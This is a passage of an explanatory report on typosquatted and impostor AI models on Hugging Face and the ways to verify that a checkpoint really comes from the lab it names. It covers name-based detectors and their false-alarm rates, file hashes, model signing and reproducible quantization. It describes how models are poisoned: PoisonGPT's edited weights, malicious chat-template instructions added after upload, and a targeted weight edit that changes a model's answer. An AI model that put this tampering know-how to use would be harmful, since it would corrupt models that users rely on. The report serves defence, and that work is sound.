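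*SourceBroken* (2026) found a similar weakness in SourceRank, a popularity-related score for Python packages, and concluded that the score can't reliably separate malicious packages on PyPI from harmless ones. A package can raise its score through URL confusion, which means linking to a reputable project's web address as if it were its own. This trick appeared in 7.0 percent of the malicious packages in the study's real-world data, compared with 4.2 percent in an older collection.

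A hub could avoid much of this problem by protecting a list of known labs' accounts, regardless of how many downloads their models have. It could also consider which repository came first, because an attacker can inflate a download count much more easily than change the creation date the hub records.

### How accurate ConfuGuard is

The 2025 version of *ConfuGuard* reports that its filter reduced false positives from 77 to 13 percent. The final version (2026) reports a smaller reduction, from 80 to 28 percent. It also reports that the filter adds an average of 14 seconds per package and that analysts have confirmed 630 attacks.

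The starting figure of 77 percent comes from packages flagged by Typomind, a detector from Neupane, Holmes and colleagues' *Beyond Typosquatting* that uses 12 rules to find confusing names. Malware scans found nothing in 640,482 of the flagged packages. Jiang and colleagues took a random sample of these and were able to inspect 601. They judged that 464, or 77 percent, were harmless and that the other 137 were probably prepared for later attacks. The figure is the share of the inspected packages that were harmless, so it doesn't measure how often Typomind flags harmless packages.

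The labels are uncertain. Two researchers independently classified the first 200 packages, with an agreement score of 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences, one of them classified the rest alone.

ConfuGuard did worse on packages that analysts reviewed while the partner company was using it. It flagged 41 of 45 packages with malware and 110 of 134 suspicious packages without malware, but also 532 of 1,023 supposedly harmless ones. Some of those 532 may have been unconfirmed threats.

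*AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower detection rate for ConfuGuard on a larger version of the same collection. ConfuGuard caught 53 percent of the confusing packages and flagged 49 percent of the harmless ones. On a collection of older, publicly documented attacks, it caught 82 percent.

Li and colleagues' own detector, AgentGuard, caught 64 percent in the harder collection and flagged only 14 percent of the harmless packages. It had an advantage over ConfuGuard because they had trained it on other parts of the same collection. But both teams' results show that in realistic conditions, ConfuGuard flags about half of the harmless packages that reach its filter.

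AgentGuard's main improvement is to compare the packages' contents, including their size, file lists and code. It covers 34 software registries but not Hugging Face, where a similar check could expose some impostors. The fake Qwen2 repository had no model, so it would be far too small, and the fake Privacy Filter had a Windows batch file that OpenAI's did not. The check would do little against PoisonGPT, whose altered weights take up the same space as the originals.

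#### Results on Hugging Face

The accuracy figures come mostly from software packages, and the 2025 paper doesn't give a separate rate for Hugging Face. It does describe one new find there, a repository named Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-GGUF from an account called TheBlock. The repository resembled one from TheBloke, whose GGUF version of the French company Mistral's model had 92,000 downloads a month. "TheBlock" is two edits from "TheBloke", just within the limit.

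Jiang and colleagues call this repository suspicious but don't report any malware in it. Attackers can imitate a popular hobbyist as well as a lab, so a list of official lab accounts would not protect TheBloke's users.

The TypoSmart researchers also checked a random sample of Hugging Face repositories and found no suspicious names. The paper gives the sample size as 5,000 in one place and 10,000 in another. The researchers found 239 suspicious names in a sample of 5,000 RubyGems packages.

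### The largest count on Hugging Face

At the Internetware software conference in June 2025, researchers from Beijing University of Technology and Huazhong University of Science and Technology presented the first large-scale study of typosquatting on Hugging Face. They compared the names of just over a million models with those of the 100 most downloaded models, and compared dataset names with those of the 100 top trending datasets. They also searched organizations for squatted names.

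| | Number examined | Suspected squats | What closer inspection found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4 percent, or about 164, had suspicious and harmful features |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2 percent of a sample showed signs of deliberate impersonation |
| Organizations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8 percent, or 14 or 15, were explicitly malicious |

The 4.8 percent figure may come from a sample or a slightly different total, since neither 14 nor 15 out of 302 is exactly 4.8 percent. If the sample of datasets was typical, about 264 of the 625 were deliberate impersonations.

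The last column combines different judgments. A dataset can deliberately impersonate another without containing anything harmful, for example to attract attention, so the figures of 42.2 percent for datasets and 10.4 percent for models don't mean that datasets are four times as dangerous.

By this count, about one model in 6,200 was a harmful or suspicious lookalike. The researchers reported all the suspicious cases to Hugging Face.

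The TypoSmart result is hard to reconcile with the Internetware study, in which about 0.15 percent of models were suspected squats. At that rate, a random sample of 5,000 should contain about eight, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 2,000. TypoSmart also compared its sample with thousands of popular repositories instead of 100, which should have produced more matches. The two groups most likely used different thresholds for how similar a name has to be. There may be no single correct number of lookalikes, because the total depends so heavily on that threshold.

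### Why most name alarms are false

About nine in ten of the models that the Internetware researchers flagged by name were not suspicious or harmful. These 1,410 false alarms made up only 0.14 percent of the harmless models they examined, but harmful lookalikes are so rare that false alarms still far outnumbered correct detections.

Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are true:

share of true alarms = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

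Here *p* is the share of repositories that are impostors, *c* is the share of impostors that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless repositories that it flags. Suppose one repository in 6,000 is an impostor, and a detector catches every impostor but flags 1 percent of harmless repositories. Then 1.6 percent of its alarms would be true. For at least half of its alarms to be true, it could flag no more than about one harmless repository in 6,000.

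A second check helps but still leaves many false alarms. If a filter like ConfuGuard's were applied to the 1,574 suspected models and kept 85 percent of the harmful ones and half of the others, about 139 true alarms and 705 false ones would remain, so five out of six would still be false.

False alarms can hurt honest publishers. At one company that used ConfuGuard, the tool flagged a customer's package because it had a familiar-looking name and no description. The customer felt that this had damaged its reputation, so the company added its customers to a list of trusted publishers. This solved the immediate problem, but it also means that publishers can avoid false alarms by being customers of the company.

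Name alarms are therefore a poor basis for automatic blocking, but they give people a useful list to check. The name search narrows a million models to 1,574 suspected ones, which one person could review in about 262 hours, or six and a half working weeks, at ten minutes each.

### What the counts leave out

The true number of impostors could be much higher than the 164 or so models in the Internetware study. The study compared models with only 100 targets, while TypoSmart counted more than 13,000 popular repositories on the hub. New releases are especially likely to be missing from the top 100 because they have had little time to collect downloads. The fake Privacy Filter imitated a new release.

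Many impostors, including the fake Qwen2 models, came from accounts whose names don't resemble a lab's. Comparing only model names would find some of them, but it would also match thousands of legitimate copies.

Searches for malicious code, such as Zhao and colleagues' 2024 scan, can find impostors whatever their names, but they miss those like PoisonGPT that contain no malware. Adding the totals from malware and name searches would not give the number of impostors, since many malicious models don't imitate anyone and some repositories would be counted twice.

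A one-time scan also misses repositories that the hub has already removed. Suppose attackers publish two impostors a day, or 730 a year. If Hugging Face removes each one after a day, a scan would find about two. If removal takes 30 days, the scan would find about 60. The count therefore depends on how quickly the hub removes impostors as well as how many attackers publish.

The hub is also now more than three times as large as it was in the Internetware study. If harmful lookalikes still made up the same share of repositories, there would be about 525. That assumption is weak because a single attacker in the 2026 campaigns could publish dozens of repositories in a few days.

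These numbers don't measure how many victims there were, and the 14 or 15 malicious organizations could have had many or none. A suspected squat might be an empty repository that nobody has opened, while one impostor on the trending list could reach thousands of people.

### Lookalikes that turn malicious later

Some lookalikes contain nothing harmful when they are first scanned. *dep confusion and typosquatting* (2024), from the software security standards project SLSA, describes an attack in which someone publishes a faithful copy of a popular package under a similar name, waits until people have built it into their own software, and then releases a malicious update. Users have no reason to replace the copy before the update because it does everything they expect.

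Jiang and colleagues looked for this pattern in 240 npm packages that had confusing names and contained malware. In 32 of them, or 13.3 percent, the malware appeared at least five days after the first release.

The earlier TypoSmart paper breaks down the delays:

| Time before the malware appeared | Packages |
|---|---|
| Same day | 208 |
| 5 to 7 days | 2 |
| 13 days | 28 |
| 64 days | 1 |
| 163 days | 1 |
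| 634 days | 1 |

(These add up to 241, one more than the stated total.)

One person or group may well have published most of the 28 packages with the same 13-day delay, since 28 separate attackers would be unlikely to all wait exactly that long. If so, the data contain only a handful of independent decisions to wait, and 13.3 percent is an unreliable estimate of how often attackers do so.

The dates are estimates too. The registry had removed the packages, so the researchers used the date of each package's last version before removal. A package that was malicious from the start would look like a delayed attack if its owner later updated it.

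Delayed attacks still happen, including at least one on Hugging Face. Mir2k uploaded models with clean chat templates and added the malicious instructions days later. Nobody has published a rate for Hugging Face comparable to the npm figure.

To catch such attacks early, Jiang and colleagues count a package as a threat if it appears to imitate another one deceptively, even if it contains no malware. Of the first 301 threats that analysts confirmed with ConfuGuard, 230 were apparent imitations without malware and 63 contained malware. The final paper's 630 "real attacks" may therefore include many packages that had not harmed anyone. Some of their owners might never have added malware, but this can't be checked after a registry removes the package.

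Rescanning a repository after every change is a more direct way to catch a delayed attack and doesn't require guessing the owner's intentions. But it works only if the scanner can recognise the malicious addition, and antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag Mir2k's new templates.

A name search can also miss repositories named after unreleased models, like Mir2k's 12 empty repositories. ConfuGuard chooses its targets by downloads, and an unreleased model has none.

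## Checking that a checkpoint comes from the lab it names

Someone looking for a particular model has an easier task than a program that searches millions of repositories for lookalikes, because they already know which lab should have published it. They still have to find out which account the lab uses and whether the files are the ones it released. Several common checks show only that a download arrived intact or that loading it won't run code, and an impostor's files can pass them.

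### Following the link from the lab's website

The easiest check is to open the lab's own website and follow its link to the model hub, which takes about a minute. The link shows that whoever runs the website regards that account as the lab's. This rules out EleuterAI, facebook-llama, Open-OSS and the accounts behind the fake Qwen2 models, because labs don't link to accounts that impersonate them. A verification badge on the account can support the result.

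The user has to reach the lab's website independently of the model page, since an impostor could link to a copy of the site at a similar web address. The check also fails if an attacker has stolen a lab member's login and replaced the files, because the link still leads to the lab's real account. It is also little use for unofficial versions, since OpenAI has no particular reason to link to a hobbyist's GGUF copy of its model, even a good one.

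### Keeping a list of approved accounts

A company can do this check once for each lab, save the account names and have its software refuse everything else. The central part of such a program is short:

```
approved = {"openai", "EleutherAI", "meta-llama", "Qwen"}
if address.split("/")[0] not in approved:
    raise ValueError("Unapproved publisher")
```

The code compares the part of the address before the slash with the names on the list and stops if none match. It has to compare whole names, because a rule that accepted any account name containing "openai" would also accept a newly registered "openai-official".

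According to Hugging Face's *Network Security*, an administrator at a company on the Enterprise Plus plan can block a type of repository, such as all models, and enter exceptions in a field called "Always allowed". The policy applies to employees who reach the hub from the company's own network addresses, so it might not cover an engineer's laptop on a home connection. The administrator can also block downloads but leave the model cards readable. This is convenient for research, but an engineer could still follow a malicious card's instructions to download a program from another site.

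Companies that keep their own store of approved software can apply a similar rule there. Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* includes a sample policy that allows models only from chosen publishers, such as NVIDIA and Microsoft.

The main drawback of a short list is that it excludes many useful models. Many quantized models come from hobbyists, so someone has to review requests for exceptions, preferably for single repositories rather than whole accounts. Some institutions leave much of this work to a cloud provider's catalogue. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) describes Hugging Face's integration with Microsoft's Azure, which requires Safetensors files, restricts trust_remote_code and scans models before a customer can import them. Those rules reduce the risk from malicious code, but a poisoned model in Safetensors format could satisfy all three.

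### Fixing a commit hash

A user who passes a commit hash to the download command's `--revision` option gets the same version of a repository every time. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the option also accepts a tag, a readable label such as "v1.1". A tag is less secure because the repository's owner can delete it and recreate it on a different version.

Pinning the hash protects a team from later changes, like the hidden instructions that Mir2k added to its chat templates days after uploading the models. But the team also misses corrections until someone reviews the new version and updates the hash.

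A commit hash doesn't identify the publisher. A team that copied one from the impostor EleuterAI's page would have received the same poisoned model each time. A hash from the genuine repository is more useful because the download fails if someone requests that hash from a lookalike address. If the impostor has copied the lab's version history, the download works, but the user gets the lab's files.

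Pinning the commit hash also helps when a lab deletes or renames its account and an outsider registers the old name. Unit 42 registered old names that were still listed in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, and Legit Security registered sberbank-ai, the former name of ai-forever. A name check passes in these cases because the lab really did use that address, but a request for the old commit hash fails because the new owner's repository doesn't contain that version.

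### Comparing file hashes

A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command compares the hashes of downloaded files with the hub's records for a repository that the user names. This can show that the files downloaded correctly, but not that the repository belongs to the lab its name suggests. An intact download of the misspelled EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B would have passed a check against that repository's records.

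The command can do something more useful, which is to compare a folder from any source with the lab's repository:

`hf cache verify openai/privacy-filter --local-dir ./copy --fail-on-extra-files`

This reports an error if a file in the folder differs from OpenAI's or if the folder contains files that OpenAI's repository doesn't. Without the last option, extra files produce only a warning.

If a file's hash exactly matches the one in the lab's repository, that is very strong evidence that the file is the lab's, no matter who uploaded it. A mismatch is harder to interpret. PoisonGPT's weights would have failed the comparison, but so would a legitimate GGUF version of GPT-J-6B, because quantizing a model or saving it in another format changes the hash. The comparison requires access to the lab's repository, and a team that has found the repository can usually download the model from there. The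 comparison is therefore most useful for files the team already has, such as a folder that a former colleague left on a server.

### Safetensors with trust_remote_code off

Loading only Safetensors weights and setting `trust_remote_code=False` limits what an impostor can do but does not verify who published the model. In Transformers, adding `use_safetensors=True` to the `from_pretrained` call prevents the library from falling back on a pickle file. If the library was up to date, these settings would have blocked the pickle in lqc_model and the cryptocurrency miners in the fake Qwen2 repositories.

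These precautions cause little inconvenience for most models. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 models on Hugging Face, or 1.74 percent. The share may be higher among models that people use, since the count gives DeepSeek-R1 the same weight as an abandoned experiment.

The settings would not have helped against PoisonGPT, whose false answer was in the weights. They also can't stop users from following a model card's instructions to run a separate script, as with the fake Privacy Filter.

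### How model signing works

Model signing is the only one of these checks designed to tie files to a publisher wherever the files are stored. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a project that develops a standard format and a free tool for it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. Signing and checking a model works like this:

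1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration files as well as the weights.
2. It puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher has, and saves the result as a separate signature file.
4. The user downloads the model and the signature file. The user's program computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
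5. The program checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that the signer is the one the user expected.

A small example shows how anyone can check a signature that only the publisher can make. It uses RSA, one of the older signature formulas, with numbers far too small to be secure. Suppose the hash of the manifest is 4, the lab's private key is 7, and its public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33. To sign, the lab raises 4 to the power of 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33:

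4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The signature is 16. To check it, the user raises 16 to the power of 3 and again divides by 33:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The remainder is 4, the same as the manifest's hash, so the signature is valid. If an attacker changed a file and the manifest's hash became 7, the old signature would still give 4 and the check would fail. Real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

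Keeping a private key secret for years is difficult, so the OpenSSF project recommends Sigstore, a service that removes the need to do so. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links a key to the account's identity just long enough to sign one model. The signature goes into a public log that people can add to but not delete from. A lab that watches the log can spot a model someone signed in its name without permission.

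The signature has to cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only some of the files, such as the weights, which lets an attacker change the templates and configuration. The paper's attack works under those conditions but fails if the publisher signs every file and the user verifies them all.

### Valid signatures from impostors

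An impostor can sign a model too. In the RSA example, the attacker could create a new key pair with 43 as the private key and 3 and 85 as the public key. The attacker's signature for the altered manifest would be 48, and checking it with the attacker's public key would succeed:

48³ = 110,592 = 1,301 × 85 + 7

The remainder is 7, which matches the altered manifest. With the lab's public key, the remainder would be 9 and the check would fail. So a valid signature protects users only if they already know whose key or identity to expect.

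To check a Sigstore signature with the OpenSSF tool, the user has to enter the expected identity and the login service that verifies it. IBM tells users to enter Granite.Preview@ibm.com for its Granite models. If the user gets this address from IBM's website, a successful check shows that someone with access to that IBM account signed the files. The check doesn't show this if the user copies the expected identity from an impostor's model card, because the impostor can list their own identity there and sign the files with it.

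An attacker posing as IBM can't easily log in to Sigstore with an ibm.com address, so the signature would have to come from a different address, which a careful user might notice. But the OpenSSF format also accepts self-signed certificates, whose creators can enter any name, including "OpenAI". A program that displayed that name next to the word "valid" would make an impostor more convincing.

Attackers can also get a genuine signature by breaking into the publisher's release process. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes an attack on the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024. The first malicious releases came from the project's own automated release process and carried valid attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from. The attackers uploaded later releases with a stolen access token. These had no attestations,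 which helped investigators tell the two sets of releases apart.

#### Automatic signing by the hub

Google's security team and the hub Kaggle tested a system that signs models during upload, with no extra work for publishers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the prototype used the uploader's identity on the hub and put an end to "guessing whether a model came from 'Meta' or a spoofed account".

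A hub's automatic signature shows which account uploaded a checkpoint, but not whether that account belongs to the lab it names. If someone registered facebook-llama, the hub would put valid signatures on that account's uploads. Users would still have to know that Meta's account is called meta-llama. Automatic signing does help detect changes made after the upload, for instance by a website that redistributes the model.

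### Who signs models in 2026

A few large companies sign their models:

| Company | What it signs | How a user knows the signer |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | All models it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 | A public certificate from NVIDIA's website |
| IBM | All Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face | An IBM email address, given in IBM's instructions |
| Cohere | All Command models on Hugging Face, as of October 2025 | Not stated in its announcement |

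NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses the page for Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example of one with a "Signed" badge. The signature comes from NVIDIA, which packages and distributes the model. It shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, and a user who relies on it is trusting NVIDIA to have started with Meta's weights.

IBM still calls signing an experimental feature. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announces the company's signatures as a way to improve integrity and authenticity. OpenAI's repository for Privacy Filter also contains a signature file.

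Signing is rare outside this group. It is "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face today", according to *modelvet*, a free tool that checks downloaded models for signatures. Nobody seems to have published a count for 2026, but so few honest publishers sign that a missing signature is weak evidence against a model.

Model publishers now have a good signing tool, but most are not required to use it. Requiring signatures could increase signing faster than improving the tools would. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared signing on Hugging Face with three software registries and found that requiring signatures increased their number, while special-purpose tools improved their quality. It also found that publishers who start signing tend to continue.

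### Reproducing a quantized copy

A lab's signature on its weights doesn't cover a GGUF version that somebody else makes from them. The person who made the GGUF file can sign it, but that signature doesn't show that they converted the lab's weights honestly. One way to check is to repeat the conversion from the lab's weights and compare the hashes.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 were suitable for the study. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. No repository described the computing environment, such as the processor type and arithmetic settings, although 19 model cards named the version of the conversion program.

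The arithmetic settings matter because computers round numbers. For example, a computer working with two significant digits gets 0.06 for 1.2 × 1.3 − 1.5 if it rounds only at the end, but 0.1 if it rounds 1.56 to 1.6 before subtracting. Differences like this can slightly change the weights that the conversion program stores, and one different byte is enough to change the hash.

The missing information was sometimes easy to recover. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. After supplying the arithmetic setting and, for some models, the exact level of compression for each part, they reproduced seven of the files on ordinary PC processors and five on Arm processors. They also found a setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested and made the model only 0.06 percent worse at predicting text. The conversion program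 llama.cpp did not use that setting by default in September 2026.

Reproducing a file proves that the conversion wasn't tampered with, but the starting weights also have to be genuine. An attacker could prepare full-precision weights that become harmful when quantized, as in *Mind the Gap*, and convert them correctly. Anyone who repeated the conversion from the attacker's weights would get the same harmful file.

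### Comparing weights and behaviour with the original

When an exact comparison isn't possible, a user can test whether two models are similar enough to suggest that one derives from the other. Researchers often call this fingerprinting, because training leaves patterns in the weights that remain after further training and compression.

modelDNA, the tool from Bin Adil and Aamir that samples a model's weights, made no mistakes in its test, but the test was small. By the usual statistical standard, a perfect result on 13 related and 107 unrelated pairings is still compatible with a tool that finds the parent only 80 percent of the time and gives a false match in nearly 3 percent of unrelated pairings.

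A test like this is useful against an impostor that offers the wrong model. For example, one timdedid repository had "qwen3.8" in its name but contained a small Qwen3 model. Comparing its weights with those of the real Qwen3.8 should show that they don't match.

Fingerprinting is a poor test for tampering, because a poisoned copy does derive from the original. A fingerprinting tool could correctly identify PoisonGPT as a descendant of GPT-J-6B, but that would not prove PoisonGPT is safe.

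Checking only a sample of the weights makes small changes even easier to miss. If a model has *N* blocks of weights, an attacker has altered *m* of them and the user checks *k* at random, the chance of checking at least one altered block is:

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) ÷ C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* blocks out of *N*. If the user checks a tenth of the blocks in a large model, the chance of catching the change is 10 percent when one block is altered and about 65 percent when ten are. A hash covers every byte, so it would catch either change.

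#### Telling tampering from rounding differences

Liu and Tsai also tested whether someone who couldn't reproduce a GGUF file exactly could still detect tampering in it. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, different arithmetic settings typically moved the affected weights by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored four-bit value by one step, the smallest edit an attacker can make to it, typically moved the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations.

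This gap allowed them to set a simple rule that flags a model if too many of its weights have changed by a large amount. The rule caught every test model in which random edits affected at least 0.2 percent of the weights. It did not flag the one published file they had held out, though one file is little evidence about the rate of false alarms.

An attacker would choose edits deliberately. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the weights for one word, which raised the model's score for that word without triggering any of their statistical checks. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method failed on "two plus two equals", but a user can't assume that an attacker's target will also be hard to change.

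#### Comparing answers

Comparing the answers of two models is easier than comparing their weights and works even if a company offers the model only as an online service. It can quickly expose a copy that is much worse than the original or belongs to another model family, but it can't rule out a backdoor. If a backdoor responds to one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of triggering it.

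### AICert and hardware-backed proofs

Huynh and Hardouin made PoisonGPT partly to argue for a stronger kind of proof, one that connects a model to the data and code that produced it. They point out that a user can't check this connection by retraining the model, because random differences in hardware and software give different weights each time. Retraining a large model would also cost too much.

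Their company, Mithril Security, proposed to solve the problem with AICert, a tool that would give each model an identity card backed by secure hardware. In general, such a proof works as follows:

1. A processor or security chip with a built-in private key records hashes of the training program and the data.
2. The machine trains the model in an environment that its operator can't secretly change.
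3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the hashes of the program, the data and the finished weights.
4. The user checks the signature with the hardware maker's certificate and compares the hash of the downloaded weights with the one in the statement.

If EleutherAI had published a card like this for GPT-J-6B, PoisonGPT's weights would not have matched it. An attacker could still run the editing program on secure hardware and get a valid card for the poisoned model. The card would correctly list the program and the data, but someone would have to read them to discover the edit. Users would also need to know which card belonged to the lab, just as they need to know which signature to expect.

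AICert was unreleased when Mithril Security announced it in 2023, and it does not appear to have become a normal part of model releases. NVIDIA's and IBM's instructions for checking a model rely on ordinary signatures and don't mention proofs of training. Liu and Tsai don't mention AICert in their discussion of ways to verify a model's origin, and they treat hardware proofs as a fallback for when nobody can reproduce the file.

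*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that controls which machines can run a model. This could help a lab protect its weights from theft, but it doesn't show how the lab made them. The standard's public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

### Two pages for Privacy Filter

Suppose a team in May 2026 wants OpenAI's Privacy Filter and finds two pages, openai/privacy-filter and Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The descriptions are almost identical, and the Open-OSS page is first on the hub's trending list. The checks would give these results:

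| Check | openai/privacy-filter | Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link from OpenAI's announcement | Leads here | Doesn't lead here | Yes |
| List of approved accounts | "openai" is on it | "Open-OSS" isn't | Yes |
| Fixed commit hash from the same page | Works | Works | No |
| File hashes from the same page | Match | Match | No |
| File hashes from OpenAI's repository | Match | At least two extra files | Yes |
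| Safetensors with trust_remote_code off | Loads | Doesn't run the script, but doesn't stop the user from running it | No |
| Any valid signature | Passes if the signature file is sound | Passes if the attacker has signed the files | No |
| Signature from an identity that OpenAI has confirmed | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| Similar weights or answers | Passes | Passes if the attacker copied the weights | No |

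The attacker could also have copied OpenAI's signature file. If that signature covers the whole folder, verification would still fail, because the attacker added start.bat and loader.py. For the same reason, IBM's instructions tell users to make sure they haven't added, removed or changed any files before checking a signature.

Every check that distinguishes the two pages relies on a source outside the Open-OSS page, namely OpenAI's announcement, repository or signing identity. Comparing weights or answers with those of OpenAI's model also uses an outside source, but a copy of OpenAI's weights would pass. The remaining checks use only what the attacker supplied.

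The team doesn't need all nine. It can follow the link in OpenAI's announcement and add "openai" to its list of approved accounts. Before downloading anything, it can list the repository's files and their sizes:

`hf download openai/privacy-filter --dry-run`

The same command for Open-OSS/privacy-filter would have shown the Windows batch file. The team can then record the current commit hash, download that commit and load the Safetensors weights with trust_remote_code off. This takes perhaps ten minutes the first time, and the next person only has to use the saved address and hash.
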